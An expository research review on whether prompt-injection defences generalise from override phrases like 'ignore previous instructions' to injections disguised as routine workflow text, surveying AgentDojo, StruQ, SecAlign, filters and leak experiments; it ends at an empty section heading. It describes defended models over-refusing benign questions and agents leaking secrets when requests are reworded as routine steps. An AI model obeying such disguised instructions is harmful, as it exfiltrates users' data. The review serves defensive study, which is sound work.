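# Do prompt-injection defences generalise from override phrases to injections disguised as routine workflow text?

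## Prompt injection, override phrases and injections disguised as routine text

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. An attacker places text where the model will read it, and the model acts on the text as if it came from someone authorised to give it instructions. A chatbot attacked this way usually gives an odd or embarrassing answer. But an AI agent, a program in which the model can read email, open files, browse the web and send things on a user's behalf, can pay the wrong account or email a confidential file to a stranger.

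Developers have proposed dozens of defences against prompt injection, but they tend to test them on a few familiar attack wordings, the most famous being "ignore previous instructions". Attackers can word the same demand differently, for instance as a routine step in an office procedure.

### How an agent reads its instructions

Suppose an accounts clerk asks an agent to enter a supplier's invoice for payment. The language model that runs the agent receives the clerk's request, standing instructions from the developer and a list of tools it may call. The model cannot open a file by itself, so it writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and supplies the details. An ordinary program carries out the call and adds the result to the model's input. The model then reads the whole input again, including the invoice, and writes either another tool call or a final reply.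 *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a widely used version of this loop as a cycle of thought, action and observation. The observation is the weak point because its text comes from whoever wrote the invoice.

A language model receives all its input as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) pointed out that developers were building applications by joining a user's text to a prewritten prompt. He compared this to SQL injection, an old attack in which a hostile username becomes part of a database command. Parameterised queries prevent that attack by sending the value separately from the command, so the database never runs the value as code. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but by April 2023 he had concluded that it was extremely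 difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, reaches much the same conclusion. It says that there is only ever a "next token" inside a language model, so developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

Developers use tags to show where each part of the input starts and ends, such as a user's turn or a tool result, and they train models to respect the tags. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, summarise the ranking that several vendors publish, in which the developer's prompt stands above the user's message, and tool outputs, web pages and uploaded files have no authority. Models learn to follow this ranking in training, but nothing in their architecture enforces it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), found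 that when the tags and the style of the text indicate different speakers, the model's internal representation of who is speaking follows the style. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports that in June 2026 a researcher who contributes to OWASP, a volunteer organisation that publishes lists of software risks, still described the problem as architectural and unsolved.

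### From typed attacks to planted ones

In the first published attacks, the attacker was the user. Willison's post reports an example by Riley Goodside, who asked GPT-3 to translate into French a sentence that told it to ignore the translation task. GPT-3 obeyed the sentence. Two months later, in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) measured how often such attacks worked. They tried short handwritten attacks on 35 application prompts from OpenAI's examples page. Attacks meant to make the model print a string of the attacker's choosing succeeded up to 58.6% of the time, and attacks meant to make it reveal the application's own prompt succeeded up to 23.6% of the time. The newest GPT-3 model they tried was the easiest to hijack, while the smallest was hijacked in only 13.8% of attempts.

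An attack of this kind mostly lets users misuse an application they already have access to. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that an attacker need not use the application. If a model retrieves web pages, an attacker can put instructions on a page and wait for the model to retrieve it. Emails, code repositories and shared documents work equally well, and the instructions can be invisible to a human reader. Greshake and colleagues found that hidden text on a page could steer Bing Chat when a user opened the chat in the sidebar of Microsoft's browser. They compared processing retrieved text to running code from an unknown source.

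They named this indirect prompt injection, meaning instructions that a third party plants in content an AI agent reads while working for its user. Damianakis and Psounis divide the model's input into three parts: a system prompt *s*, a user message *u*, and data *d*, which includes documents, tool outputs and web pages. A model that behaves as intended follows *s* and *u* and treats *d* as material to work on. Injection is direct when an attacker inserts text into *u* and indirect when the attacker inserts it into *d*.

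Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, list three demonstrations of indirect prompt injection on real products. With Microsoft 365 Copilot, one malicious email was enough to leak internal data to the attacker, and the recipient did not have to click on anything. A message in a public GitHub issue led an agent to publish material from its user's private repositories. A post in a public Slack channel caused Slack's AI assistant to leak content from private channels.

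### The override and the processing note

An attacker who can add one paragraph to the clerk's invoice might want the agent to email the company's supplier list to an outside address.

The attacker could write a paragraph that declares all earlier instructions void and orders the agent to send the list. This is a canonical template, a widely reused attack wording that openly overrides the agent's task. The attacker could instead write a paragraph that looks like an ordinary invoice note and mentions sending the list as one of the steps in handling this supplier's account. It would contain no override phrase and claim no special authority. This is an implicit injection, which passes as a normal workflow message, tool notice or piece of documentation.

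If either attack works, the agent makes the same tool call, with the same attachment and recipient, so polite wording does not reduce the harm to the clerk's company. Because the wording is only a means of getting the model to produce that call, Damianakis and Psounis separate an injection's request (the behaviour the attacker wants) from its construction (how the rest of the text is built around the request). In their scheme, a plain command, an override and a step embedded in the user's task are three ways of building an attack around the same request.

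Researchers can use this separation in experiments by keeping the harmful action the same and changing the wording. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) tested an agent that held a dummy secret. They tried to cause the same leak with blunt injections and with versions reworded to read as ordinary data handling. Rashidi likewise kept the target and the required action constant across four styles of injection, including a bare request and one phrased as help for the user.

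Real attackers have also disguised injections as routine text. In the Copilot case, which its discoverers named EchoLeak, the email's instructions were addressed to the human recipient and phrased as routine steps. Damianakis and Psounis interpret this as a way to evade the classifier Microsoft had deployed. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) classes the GitHub attack as "on-topic" and "task-preserving". The planted issue looked like a legitimate bug report, the user asked the agent to deal with it, and the agent took the harmful actions as part of doing so.

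Injections disguised as routine text are hard to catch because legitimate documents are also full of instructions. Kale and Vishwanath define an injection as text in a tool output that directs the agent to do something other than what its user requested. Under this definition, a reminder to bring a laptop to Thursday's workshop is an instruction but not an injection, because it is meant for a human reader and not the agent. Identifying an injection therefore requires comparing the instruction with what the user wanted, not just detecting that an instruction is present.

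A defence can flag an override phrase without comparing it to the user's request, because hardly any genuine invoice tells the reader to disregard earlier instructions. It does need that comparison for an injection disguised as a processing note, since genuine invoices also say where to send the money, by what date and under which reference, and an agent that ignored these details would be useless for paying them. If the clerk tells the agent to follow whatever steps the file sets out, the request gives much weaker grounds for treating any particular step as foreign. The problem is harder still with tool documentation, because agents are meant to obey it.

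### AgentDojo and its fixed templates

Much of the evidence on defences comes from one test environment, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It simulates four applications: an office workspace with email, calendar and files, a Slack-like messaging service, a travel-booking service and a bank. Each application has working tools and made-up data, along with user tasks, such as paying a bill saved as a text file, and attacker tasks, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The first version paired every user task with every attacker task in the same application, which gave 629 test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that there are now over 900.

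In each case the attacker's text sits where an outsider could plausibly have put it, inside an email body or a file. After the run, a short program checks the simulated application's state to determine whether the money was transferred or the message was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

The test cases specify what the attacker wants and where the text goes, and a template supplies the wording. Version 1.2.2, which Kale and Vishwanath used, has six templates. Some put a short phrase before the attacker's task, for example a to-do label, an order to ignore previous instructions or an imitation of a system message. Others wrap the task in a formatted block that addresses the agent and is signed with the user's name. The strongest wording in the original study is of this second type.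 It openly puts another task ahead of the user's, in a conspicuous format, but does not tell the agent to forget the user's task.

Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that others could add attacks aimed at particular defences, because they considered it extremely easy to build a defence that stops any specific attack and little else. Their own results supported this concern. When they compared four attack wordings against GPT-4o, the choice made a large difference, and picking the best of the four for each case raised success by another 10%. Just addressing GPT-4o by the name of a rival model cut the success rate from 45.8% to 23.7%.

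Yet researchers kept using the templates, probably mainly because they are convenient. A template can turn any attacker task into an attack, so one wording can be used in hundreds of test cases without extra work, and research groups that use the same template can compare their results. Writing a believable processing note takes longer because it has to suit the invoice, the user's request and the attacker's aim. Kale and Vishwanath say they built all their test cases from one template because its clear start and end markers let them swap the contents. AgentDojo also remains a standard choice for new work. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used it to test 13 models from six providers.

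Damianakis and Psounis sorted thousands of published attack templates into six classes, based on which of the model's decisions the wording targets. The agent benchmarks that researchers commonly use to evaluate defences cover between two and four of the six. Of the 36 AgentDojo templates in their collection, 94% imitate a trusted format and 89% offer a social reason to comply, such as a claim to be the user. None places the request inside an invented role or scenario. A good AgentDojo score is therefore evidence that a defence works against similar attacks, but only weak evidence that it works against other kinds.

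### Two numbers that need each other

Studies of defences usually report two figures. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Benign utility is the share of tasks the agent completes with the defence on and no attack present.

A defence can easily achieve a low attack success rate by preventing the agent from doing its work. An agent that refuses to open files will never obey an instruction in a file, but it also can't process invoices. Debenedetti and colleagues found a milder form of this problem when they added an off-the-shelf detector that stopped the agent whenever a tool result looked suspicious. Attack success fell to about 8%, but the detector raised so many false alarms that the agent failed many of its ordinary tasks.

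A low attack success rate can also reflect an agent's incompetence. Among the 2024 models in the AgentDojo study, the more capable ones tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest this is because weak agents often failed to complete the attacker's task even when they tried to follow the injection.

Rashidi's experiment shows a third reason an attack success rate can be low, which is that the agent may finish before it reaches the injection. The experiment placed injections at different points in a sequence of tool calls, with 20 scenarios at each point. Against GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded in 60% of runs when the injection was in the first tool result and in 20% when it was in the second. But in 13 of the 20 runs at the second position, the agent never reached the injection. In four of the other seven, it did what the injection asked. Seven runs are too few to estimate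 a success rate, but they are enough to show that the 20% figure is a poor measure of the model's judgement.

Benign utility has the opposite weakness, since an agent with no defence can score very well on it. Several defences in the AgentDojo study raised benign utility, presumably because they emphasised the original task. One of these, which repeated the user's request after every tool call, also held up reasonably well against the injection template used in the study. Debenedetti and colleagues still thought it unlikely to withstand an adaptive attacker, one who revises the injection after seeing how the defended agent responds. Reading the two measures together rules out defences that stop attacks by making the agent do nothing, but a defence that works only on the tested wordings can still score well on both.

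### Four kinds of defence

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 41 papers on defences. Most proposals in this literature belong to one of four broad kinds or combine them.

- Added warnings are text or markings in the model's input that tell it to treat tool results as data and to keep to the user's request.
- Filters are separate classifiers or language models that read each tool result and block or flag whatever resembles an attack.
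- Retrained models have had further training on examples of injections, so that they follow the user when planted text pulls the other way.
- Limits on actions restrict what the agent can do whatever it has read, for instance by fixing its set of tools before it opens any outside content.

The first three all need some model in the system to treat the injected paragraph differently from the legitimate text around it. Each therefore has a decision boundary between inputs it treats as attacks and inputs it treats as harmless, and the examples its developers chose strongly influence where that boundary falls. If those examples were mostly canonical templates, the defence may respond to the override phrase and ignore the request itself. A company about to let an agent process its suppliers' invoices needs to know whether a defence that stops injections containing override phrases also stops those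 disguised as routine text, and whether the answer changes with the underlying model. A defence's failures also give clues about what it learned to detect.

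## How a defence comes to recognise wording rather than intent

A filter for the clerk's invoice agent would normally be a classifier that its developer trained on examples labelled as attacks or harmless. The classifier gives each text a score *p*, its estimate of the probability that the text is an attack. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce a loss, which grows as the scores move away from the labels. The usual loss for each example is −log *p* if the text is an attack and −log(1 − *p*) if it is harmless, so a confident mistake increases the loss far more than an uncertain one. After training, the developer chooses a threshold, and the filter blocks any text that scores above it. The texts that score exactly at the threshold form the decision boundary.

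This loss does not depend on why a text got its score. Suppose nearly all the attacks in the training data contain an override phrase and hardly any of the harmless texts do. A classifier that responds only to the phrase will have a loss close to zero, so training has very little to correct. The phrase is then a surface cue, a feature of wording, format or position that correlates with attacks in the training data but does not make a text an attack. A classifier that compared each instruction with the user's request could reach the same low loss, but the comparison is much harder to learn. A filter that sees only the invoice and not the clerk's request cannot learn it at all.

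Researchers who tested several defences on the open-weight models Llama 3 and Mistral in January 2026 gave a formal version of this argument. They compared how much information about the label a surface cue carries with how much the attacker's intent carries. When the cue carries far more, training can minimise the loss by using the cue. They added that attack datasets repeat the same phrases in the same places and rarely include harmless texts that look like attacks. Without such texts, training does not penalise a classifier for relying on surface cues.

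Taken literally, their condition is impossible, because intent determines the label if the labels are correct, and no cue can carry more information about the label than intent does. The argument works if "intent" means whatever evidence of intent a model can readily extract from its input. An override phrase is easy to extract because it is a few adjacent words, whereas the evidence of intent in a processing note that asks for the supplier list is spread over the note, the clerk's request and the way the company usually deals with its suppliers.

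### How StruQ separates instructions from data

A developer can also change the model itself. Willison had hoped for a language-model equivalent of parameterised queries, and Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) tried to build one in *StruQ*. Their system combines a program that formats the input with a model trained to respect the format.

The program takes the developer's instruction and the outside data separately and joins them with separators made of reserved tokens, which ordinary text cannot produce. It also deletes any imitation of these separators from the data. An attacker can still write in the data section but cannot end it and start a new instruction section.

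The model then has to learn what the sections mean. Chen and colleagues started from a public dataset in which each sample has an instruction, usually some data to apply it to, and a good response. They left half of the samples alone, to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. In a quarter, they took an instruction from another sample and added it to the end of the data. In the remaining quarter they also put a fake answer and imitation separators in front of the added instruction, so that the original task seemed to be finished. (Samples without any data stayed clean, since there was nowhere to inject anything.)

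The target response was always the answer to the original instruction. If the instruction is to summarise a paragraph and the paragraph ends with a stray question about dinosaurs, the target is a summary. The loss is −log *p*(*y* | *x*), where *x* is the whole input and *y* is the target response. The model reduces this loss by answering as though the stray question were not an instruction to follow.

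The strongest handwritten attack succeeded 96% of the time against undefended versions of both Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, but after StruQ training no handwritten attack succeeded more than 2% of the time. Attacks that an automated search had tailored to each input did better against the trained models. One kind succeeded in 9% of cases on Llama and 36% on Mistral, and another in more than half of cases on both.

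The final training mix contained no override phrases, so StruQ cannot have learned to resist "ignore previous instructions" by memorising the phrase. When Chen and colleagues tried combining such phrases with the fake-completion samples, they gave no better protection than plain injected instructions, and the model was slightly less generally useful.

The injected instructions came from the same dataset as the legitimate ones so that the model would have to tell them apart by where they appear, not by their wording. Had they come from a different source, the model could have lowered its loss either by ignoring instructions in the data section or by ignoring instructions that sound like that source, and only the first would help against new attacks.

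Chen and colleagues retested a fine-tuned defence from BIPIA, an earlier benchmark of indirect injections. The defence had been trained on attacks from a separate source. Override attacks succeeded against it 5% of the time on BIPIA's test set and 54% of the time on StruQ's, compared with 39% and 67% against the undefended model. The defence therefore blocked most of the attacks that resembled its training data and few of the others. Chen and colleagues suspected that the choice of training instructions explained the gap, but they could not isolate its effect because BIPIA's defence also had no clean samples in its training data and handled its separators differently.

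### SecAlign and the last instruction in the input

StruQ's loss makes the right response more likely but has no term for the wrong one. A language model can produce so many different responses that making one more likely may barely affect another. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains the model on both. Each training sample contains an input with an injection, a desirable response that answers the user's instruction, and an undesirable response that answers the injected one. The injected instruction comes from another sample in the dataset, so the undesirable response already exists.

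Training uses a standard method, direct preference optimisation, whose loss can be written as

loss = −log σ(β(*g* − *b*)).

Here *g* is the logarithm of the ratio of the desirable response's probability under the model being trained to its probability under the original model, and *b* is the same quantity for the undesirable response. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, here 0.1. The loss falls as the desirable response becomes more likely relative to the undesirable one. Measuring both against the original model discourages unnecessary changes to the model during training.

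SecAlign's training injections were 90% plain added instructions and 10% fake completions, all placed at the end of the data. The resulting models resisted every handwritten attack in the main tests, and the strongest automated attack succeeded 8% of the time on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 1% on the Mistral equivalent. The automated attacks looked nothing like the training samples, so these low success rates are good evidence that SecAlign had learned more than a list of phrases. They don't show how it handles attacks reworded as routine text.

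SecAlign had, however, learned to use an injection's position as a cue. Chen and colleagues found that 6.5% of override attacks on a larger benchmark succeeded when the injection was at the end of the data, as in training, and 11.0% when it was at the start. Against the undefended model, attacks had worked better at the end. Relying on position had little effect on security, but a later paper from much of the same team showed that it could severely impair ordinary work.

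Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with injections only at the end of the input. On AgentDojo, it completed 15.5% of the ordinary tasks, against 59.8% for the undefended model. In one task, the user asked the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, and the model returned an empty reply. The system prompt had already given several instructions, so the user's request came last, and the model had learned to ignore the last instruction in the input, even when it came from the user.

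Putting about half of the training injections at the beginning of the data raised benign utility to 84.5%. Attack success on AgentDojo rose from 0% to 1.9%, but the agent that scored 0% was failing most of its ordinary tasks.

### False alarms on harmless text

The January 2026 study tested for such shortcuts by giving defended models inputs that contained no attack. It ran three tests on Llama 3 and Mistral, before and after StruQ and SecAlign training, and one of the tests also used five separate filters.

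The position test used exam questions from three collections: GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU (57 school and professional subjects) and AIME (competition mathematics). Unrelated questions were paired at random, and each prompt contained one pair and asked for both answers. A refusal was counted whenever no valid answer could be found in the output. The refusal rate for the second MMLU question rose from 4% to 90% under StruQ, although defended models could answer the same questions when each was asked alone.

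Part of this result reflects intended behaviour. The Llama 3 prompts put the second question in the section for untrusted data, where StruQ and SecAlign train a model not to follow instructions. A defended model that skipped the question was doing roughly what it had been trained to do, even though the trusted instruction asked for both answers. The Mistral prompts avoid this problem because both questions are inside the instruction. In a further Mistral test with five MMLU questions in a row, the undefended model kept answering, while the StruQ version responded much less from the second question onwards and refused more the later a question came. This is better evidence that the model learned a rule about position.

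The trigger-word test used 113 harmless prompts from the NotInject collection, each containing three words common in attacks. For comparison, it also used several thousand ordinary harmless prompts. The table shows the share of prompts each filter flagged in both sets, and in a version of the NotInject prompts with the trigger words removed.

| Filter | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with trigger words | Trigger words removed |
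|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

ProtectAI's filter is the clearest case of reacting to particular words, since removing a few of them more than halved its false alarms. Lakera's false alarms rose even more, but most of the increase remained after the words were removed, so something else about these prompts must have triggered the filter. Deepset's filter flagged about two thirds of ordinary harmless prompts, so its reaction to trigger words hardly matters.

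The effect was weaker for the fine-tuned models. The researchers asked each one to judge whether a prompt was an injection, a task that neither StruQ nor SecAlign trains. There were only 113 trigger-word prompts, and Llama 3 wrongly answered yes for 8 of them (7.1%) without a defence, 14 (12.4%) with StruQ and 18 (15.9%) with SecAlign. On Mistral, StruQ raised the rate from 2.7% to 15.0%, while SecAlign lowered it to zero. Neither method's published training mix includes override phrases, so these models can hardly have learned from their defence training to treat such words as signs of an attack. The trigger-word explanation therefore fits the filters much better than it fits the fine-tuned models.

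To test unfamiliar topics, the researchers measured accuracy on the same three exam collections, whose subjects are far from anything in the defence training. Average accuracy on Llama 3 fell from 31.6% to 12.8% with StruQ and to 22.4% with SecAlign. On Mistral it fell from 23.3% to 12.1% and 10.1% respectively. The researchers interpreted this as defensive behaviour spreading to new subjects, and they also found that defended models wrote much shorter answers. But they didn't compare these results with familiar subjects, so the drop could equally be general damage to the model's reasoning. The size of the drop is also in doubt, because Chen and colleagues found that SecAlign lowered MMLU accuracy by only two or three points on versions of the same two models.

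Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested the override phrase more directly in *The Illusion of Role Separation*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on the instruction hierarchy, OpenAI's scheme for ranking instructions by who gave them. They then took prompts that told the model to refuse certain requests and inserted a sentence telling it to disregard that restriction. The sentence appeared either in the user's message, where it had no authority, or in the system prompt, where the developer is entitled to lift their own restriction. The original model refused 100% of requests in the user case and 74% in the developer case. After fine-tuning, the figures were 99.8% and 99.2%. The training was meant to make the model distinguish between instructions by their source, but at least for this sentence, it shrank the gap between the two cases from 26 percentage points to 0.6.

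*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, names excessive refusal as one of the shortcuts a model can learn when trained on an instruction hierarchy.

### Attacks that get through

False alarms show that a defence responds to the wrong things, but not that it misses attacks. To find out whether it does, experimenters have to test it on real attacks, preferably ones in which they have changed the cue it responds to.

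Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 samples that contained no attacks, so that it couldn't succeed by memorising what attacks look like. In each sample, the system prompt set a task, such as translation, and the user's text could be read either as material for the task or as a separate request. The target response always treated the text as material. The trained model resisted about 90% of attacks in two test collections but only 33% in two others.

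Among the failures, Wang and colleagues noticed an attack phrased as a grammar-checking task, similar to the tasks that the system prompt had set during training. They suspected that the model was identifying instructions by the type of task. When they swapped the contents of the system prompt and the user's message, the model's output hardly changed. Adding swapped samples to the training data raised resistance in the two weak collections to 96% and 72%.

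The improved model had another shortcut, which was to give special weight to the text nearest the start of the input. In training, that text had always been the developer's main instruction. When Wang and colleagues put a bland general sentence before the instruction, the model began to follow attacks it had previously ignored. On one type of attack, the rate at which it followed the developer's instruction fell from 100% to below 50%. Changing only the position numbers that the model attaches to its input, and none of the words, caused a similar failure, which is strong evidence that distance from the start was the cause. More varied training data reduced this weakness too, but Wang and colleagues expected any new training set to introduce new shortcuts and doubted that developers could find and patch them all.

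In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three filters, ProtectAI v2 and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2, after setting each one's threshold so that it flagged 1% of a set of harmless prompts. At those thresholds, the filters missed between 1% and 14% of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model to break its safety rules. But they missed 69%, 69% and 97% of attacks in which an instruction inside an email or a table changed the form of the model's output, for instance by making it answer in another language.

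The threshold accounts for some of these misses, since it was so strict that the filters also missed more than half of the attacks in the dataset Biswas had used to set it. A filter's developer might also reasonably have left instructions to answer in another language out of the training data, because they are a mild sort of attack. Still, about two in five of the planted instructions succeeded against two small models with no other defence, and the ones the filters missed succeeded about as often as the ones they caught.

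To test what the filters responded to, Biswas separately varied whether an instruction sounded harmful and whether it stood alone or inside a document. The larger Prompt Guard model gave harmful-sounding instructions average scores of 0.105 alone and 0.072 inside a document, while innocuous-sounding ones got 0.001 and 0.005. Its score depended mainly on the instruction's content and little on whether a document was giving the instruction. ProtectAI's filter gave innocuous-sounding instructions an average of 0.523 alone and 0.070 inside a document, so it rated them as safer when ordinary text surrounded them.

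So a filter can depend on a surface cue other than an override phrase. Here one cue was harmful-sounding content, and the request in the clerk's invoice to send a list of suppliers to an address hardly sounds harmful.

### The same filter on a different mix of attacks

Each of these failures involves distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained or tuned on and the data it meets later. The cue accompanies attacks in the training data but stops doing so elsewhere. Ordinary testing tends to hide this because developers commonly test on a held-out part of the same dataset, which contains the same cues. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured the difference for probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of attacks from harmless text, a probe scored 0.996 on other examples from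 its training datasets and 0.912 when each test dataset was new to it.

A short calculation shows how large the effect can be. Let *q* be the share of attacks that carry a certain cue, such as an override phrase. Let *r*1 be the share of those attacks that a filter catches, and *r*0 the share it catches among attacks without the cue. The filter's recall, the share of all attacks that it catches, is

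recall = *q* × *r*1 + (1 − *q*) × *r*0.

A hypothetical filter catches 99% of attacks that carry the cue (*r*1 = 0.99) and 20% of those that don't (*r*0 = 0.20). On a benchmark where 95% of attacks carry the cue, its recall is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.20, or about 95%. At a company where only 10% of attacks carry the cue, its recall is 0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.20, or about 28%. Recall falls only because the mix of attacks is different, since the filter catches the same share of each kind in both places.

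A second invented filter catches 80% of attacks without the cue and is otherwise identical to the first. It scores about 98% on the benchmark, a three-point lead that a buyer could easily dismiss as noise. At the company it catches about 82% of attacks, nearly three times as many as the first.

Overall recall on a benchmark with a high *q* is a poor measure of *r*0 because attacks without the cue have little effect on the total. Suppose a developer publishes only a recall of 95% on a benchmark where *q* is 0.95. The filter might catch every attack with the cue and none without it, or it might catch every attack without the cue and miss about one in twenty of the rest. The published figure is compatible with any value of *r*0 from 0 to 1. If every attack in the benchmark carries the cue, *r*0 drops out of the formula, and adding more attacks of the same kind does not help to measure it. The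 developer has to report recall separately for the two groups and collect enough attacks without the cue to measure *r*0.

Collecting real-world attacks doesn't necessarily help, because researchers often find them by searching for the cue. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) describes searching online material for 3,963 indicator phrases and manually checking the matches. Every attack found this way contains at least one of the phrases, so *q* is 1 by construction if the cue is the presence of a listed phrase. A filter could catch every attack in the collection and still be useless against those the search missed. The collection also doesn't show how many attacks were missed, so the true value of *q* remains unknown.

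Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, tried a comparable list of 3,721 phrases on a month of GitHub issues, pull requests and comments. After they removed the output of automated review tools and text by the repositories' owners, 123 candidates remained, of which 116 were false positives. Some were ordinary English that happened to match, and 29 were vulnerability reports or discussions that quoted attacks. Nakibly and Babo also expected the phrases to miss attacks in other wordings and languages, so they dropped the list and searched for text that GitHub hides from human readers, regardless of its wording.

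In the formula, *q* depends only on where the filter is used, but with prompt injection the attacker can also influence it. An adaptive attacker who finds that override phrases get blocked can leave them out. Against that attacker, *q* is zero and the filter's recall is *r*0.

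## What happens when the same harmful request is reworded as a routine step

An injection without an override phrase may get past a filter, but it succeeds only if the agent follows it. Developers train many models to resist planted instructions, so an agent might ignore a disguised request even without a filter. In August 2026, Rahman and Kim tested this by asking the same agents for the same leak in many wordings.

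### One secret, many wordings

The agent had to summarise a web page. Its input also contained a confidentiality policy and a made-up secret string that unlocked nothing. The policy allowed the agent to send the secret to only one trusted address and forbade it to reveal the secret to the user. After reading the page, the agent made a single decision, either to finish with a summary or to call a tool that posts data to a web address. The tool was a mock that recorded what the agent tried to send but sent nothing.

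Each trial paired a run on a clean page with a run on a poisoned one. An attack counted as successful only if the agent leaked the secret in the poisoned run but not in the clean one, so an agent that leaked it in both runs did not raise the score. Rahman and Kim ran 20 such trials for each attack on each of their main models.

The first tests used ten classes of overt attack, only some of which resemble standard templates. One class ordered the leak directly, and another claimed that a newer policy had replaced the old one. Others hid the instruction in the page's code, encoded it, or used social pressure such as a fake IT audit. GPT-4o leaked the secret in none of its 200 trials. GPT-4o-mini leaked it in 10% of its trials, and all of those leaks came from one class, which steered the agent towards a particular tool and destination without arguing for disclosure.

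Rahman and Kim then expanded that class into eight variants, a plain baseline and seven rewordings. Five of the rewordings presented the secret as a value that an ordinary technical request has to include, and the other two used a destination whose name resembled the trusted address. The table shows average attack success rates, with the range across variants in brackets.

| Attack | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
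|---|---|---|
| Ten overt classes | 0% | 10% (0–100%) |
| Plain baseline | 0% | 0% |
| Secret as a required value (five variants) | 42% (0–100%) | 60% (0–100%) |
| Destination resembling the trusted one (two variants) | 55% (40–70%) | 100% |
| All eight variants | 40% | 62.5% |

GPT-4o leaked the secret in every trial of two variants and in no trial of two others. The 40% average includes the baseline; without it, the average is 46%. Oddly, the overt tool-steering attack always succeeded against GPT-4o-mini, but the baseline, which is supposed to be the plain form of the same attack, never did. Small differences in wording evidently affected the results even when the request was undisguised.

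Rahman and Kim tested GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and five other models released that year or earlier, so these percentages are a poor guide to agents built on the models of late 2026. Even at the time of the study, the ChatGPT product resisted the variants they tried on it. The comparison between wordings is more useful, because the model, the secret and the leak stayed the same.

### What the confidentiality policy contributed

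Rahman and Kim reran the eight variants with and without GPT-4o's policy. GPT-4o leaked the secret in 51 of 160 trials with the policy (31.9%) and 61 of 160 without it (38.1%). That difference of ten is no larger than chance variation between runs, since their main experiment had produced 64 leaks under the same conditions that now produced 51. The overt attacks stayed at 0% without the policy. These results are evidence against one possible explanation for the leaks, that GPT-4o recognised the reworded request as a breach of its policy but complied because of the text on the page. If that were the explanation, removing the policy should have made leaks much more common.

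Rahman and Kim concluded that the model was following an instruction that read as part of its task. The agent's messages are consistent with this. In one trial it described the attacker's address as the trusted one, and in another it added the secret to its summary as though it were a routine technical value.

Their test removed the written policy but not whatever GPT-4o had learned in training. Since the model ignored overt attacks even without a policy to protect the secret, it probably had some trained resistance to them. The successful rewordings apparently did not trigger that resistance, as one would expect if the model's compliance depends on how a request sounds.

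Rahman and Kim also tested two revised policies. The first prohibited signing, encoding, logging, appending or transmitting the secret "in any form", and GPT-4o leaked nothing in 120 trials. The second named specific behaviours but dropped the catch-all phrase, and the secret leaked in 39 of 80 trials (48.8%). That is higher than the 31.9% under the original policy, but the numbers of trials differ and results vary between runs, so the difference does not show that the list made things worse. The list clearly did not help much, even though it named the kinds of handling that the attacks relied on.

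Rahman and Kim called the broad policy brittle and suspected that attackers could find a phrasing that the model would not recognise as covered. They could not test this properly, because none of the new wordings they tried worked even against the original policy. The broad policy also could not interfere with the task in their experiment, since summarising a web page never requires sending a secret. The clerk's agent has to send account numbers and payment references to the bank, so a rule against transmitting them in any form would stop it from paying suppliers.

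### The same idea in other words

Each variant in the main experiment was a single fixed page, so its success rate could have depended on that particular page rather than the idea behind it. To test this, Rahman and Kim wrote five paraphrases of each of the two variants that had worked every time on GPT-4o, and ran each paraphrase ten times. The average success rate fell to 52% for one variant, with individual paraphrases ranging from 0% to 100%, and to 14% for the other, with a range of 0% to 70%.

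An attacker can try several wordings and keep the best, so the average may not be what matters to a defender. Rahman and Kim calculated that three paraphrases picked at random from the first set would include a success about 96% of the time. But this estimate is based on just five wordings, all derived from a page that was already known to work. It also assumes that a failed attempt has no consequences for the attacker, when a supplier who sends three strange invoices in a week might attract attention.

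Inventing a new disguise was much harder. Rahman and Kim wrote 13 new pages, each with a different technical pretext for including the secret, and each failed in all ten of its trials. They had predicted that some would succeed because the secret was the natural thing to put there. In a further set of runs that they examined, GPT-4o did not send anything anywhere. Yet some of the same pretexts worked in up to 60% of trials when Rahman and Kim substituted them for the pretext on a page that had already succeeded, so the surrounding text must also have mattered.

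Pretexts that called the secret a credential failed in both settings. The wording alone protected the agent, since calling the secret a credential changed neither what it was nor where it would go. Rahman and Kim offered no rule for predicting which pages would work. Their results show that some routine-sounding wordings reliably got past GPT-4o, but not that routine wording generally does.

### The same model as agent and as detector

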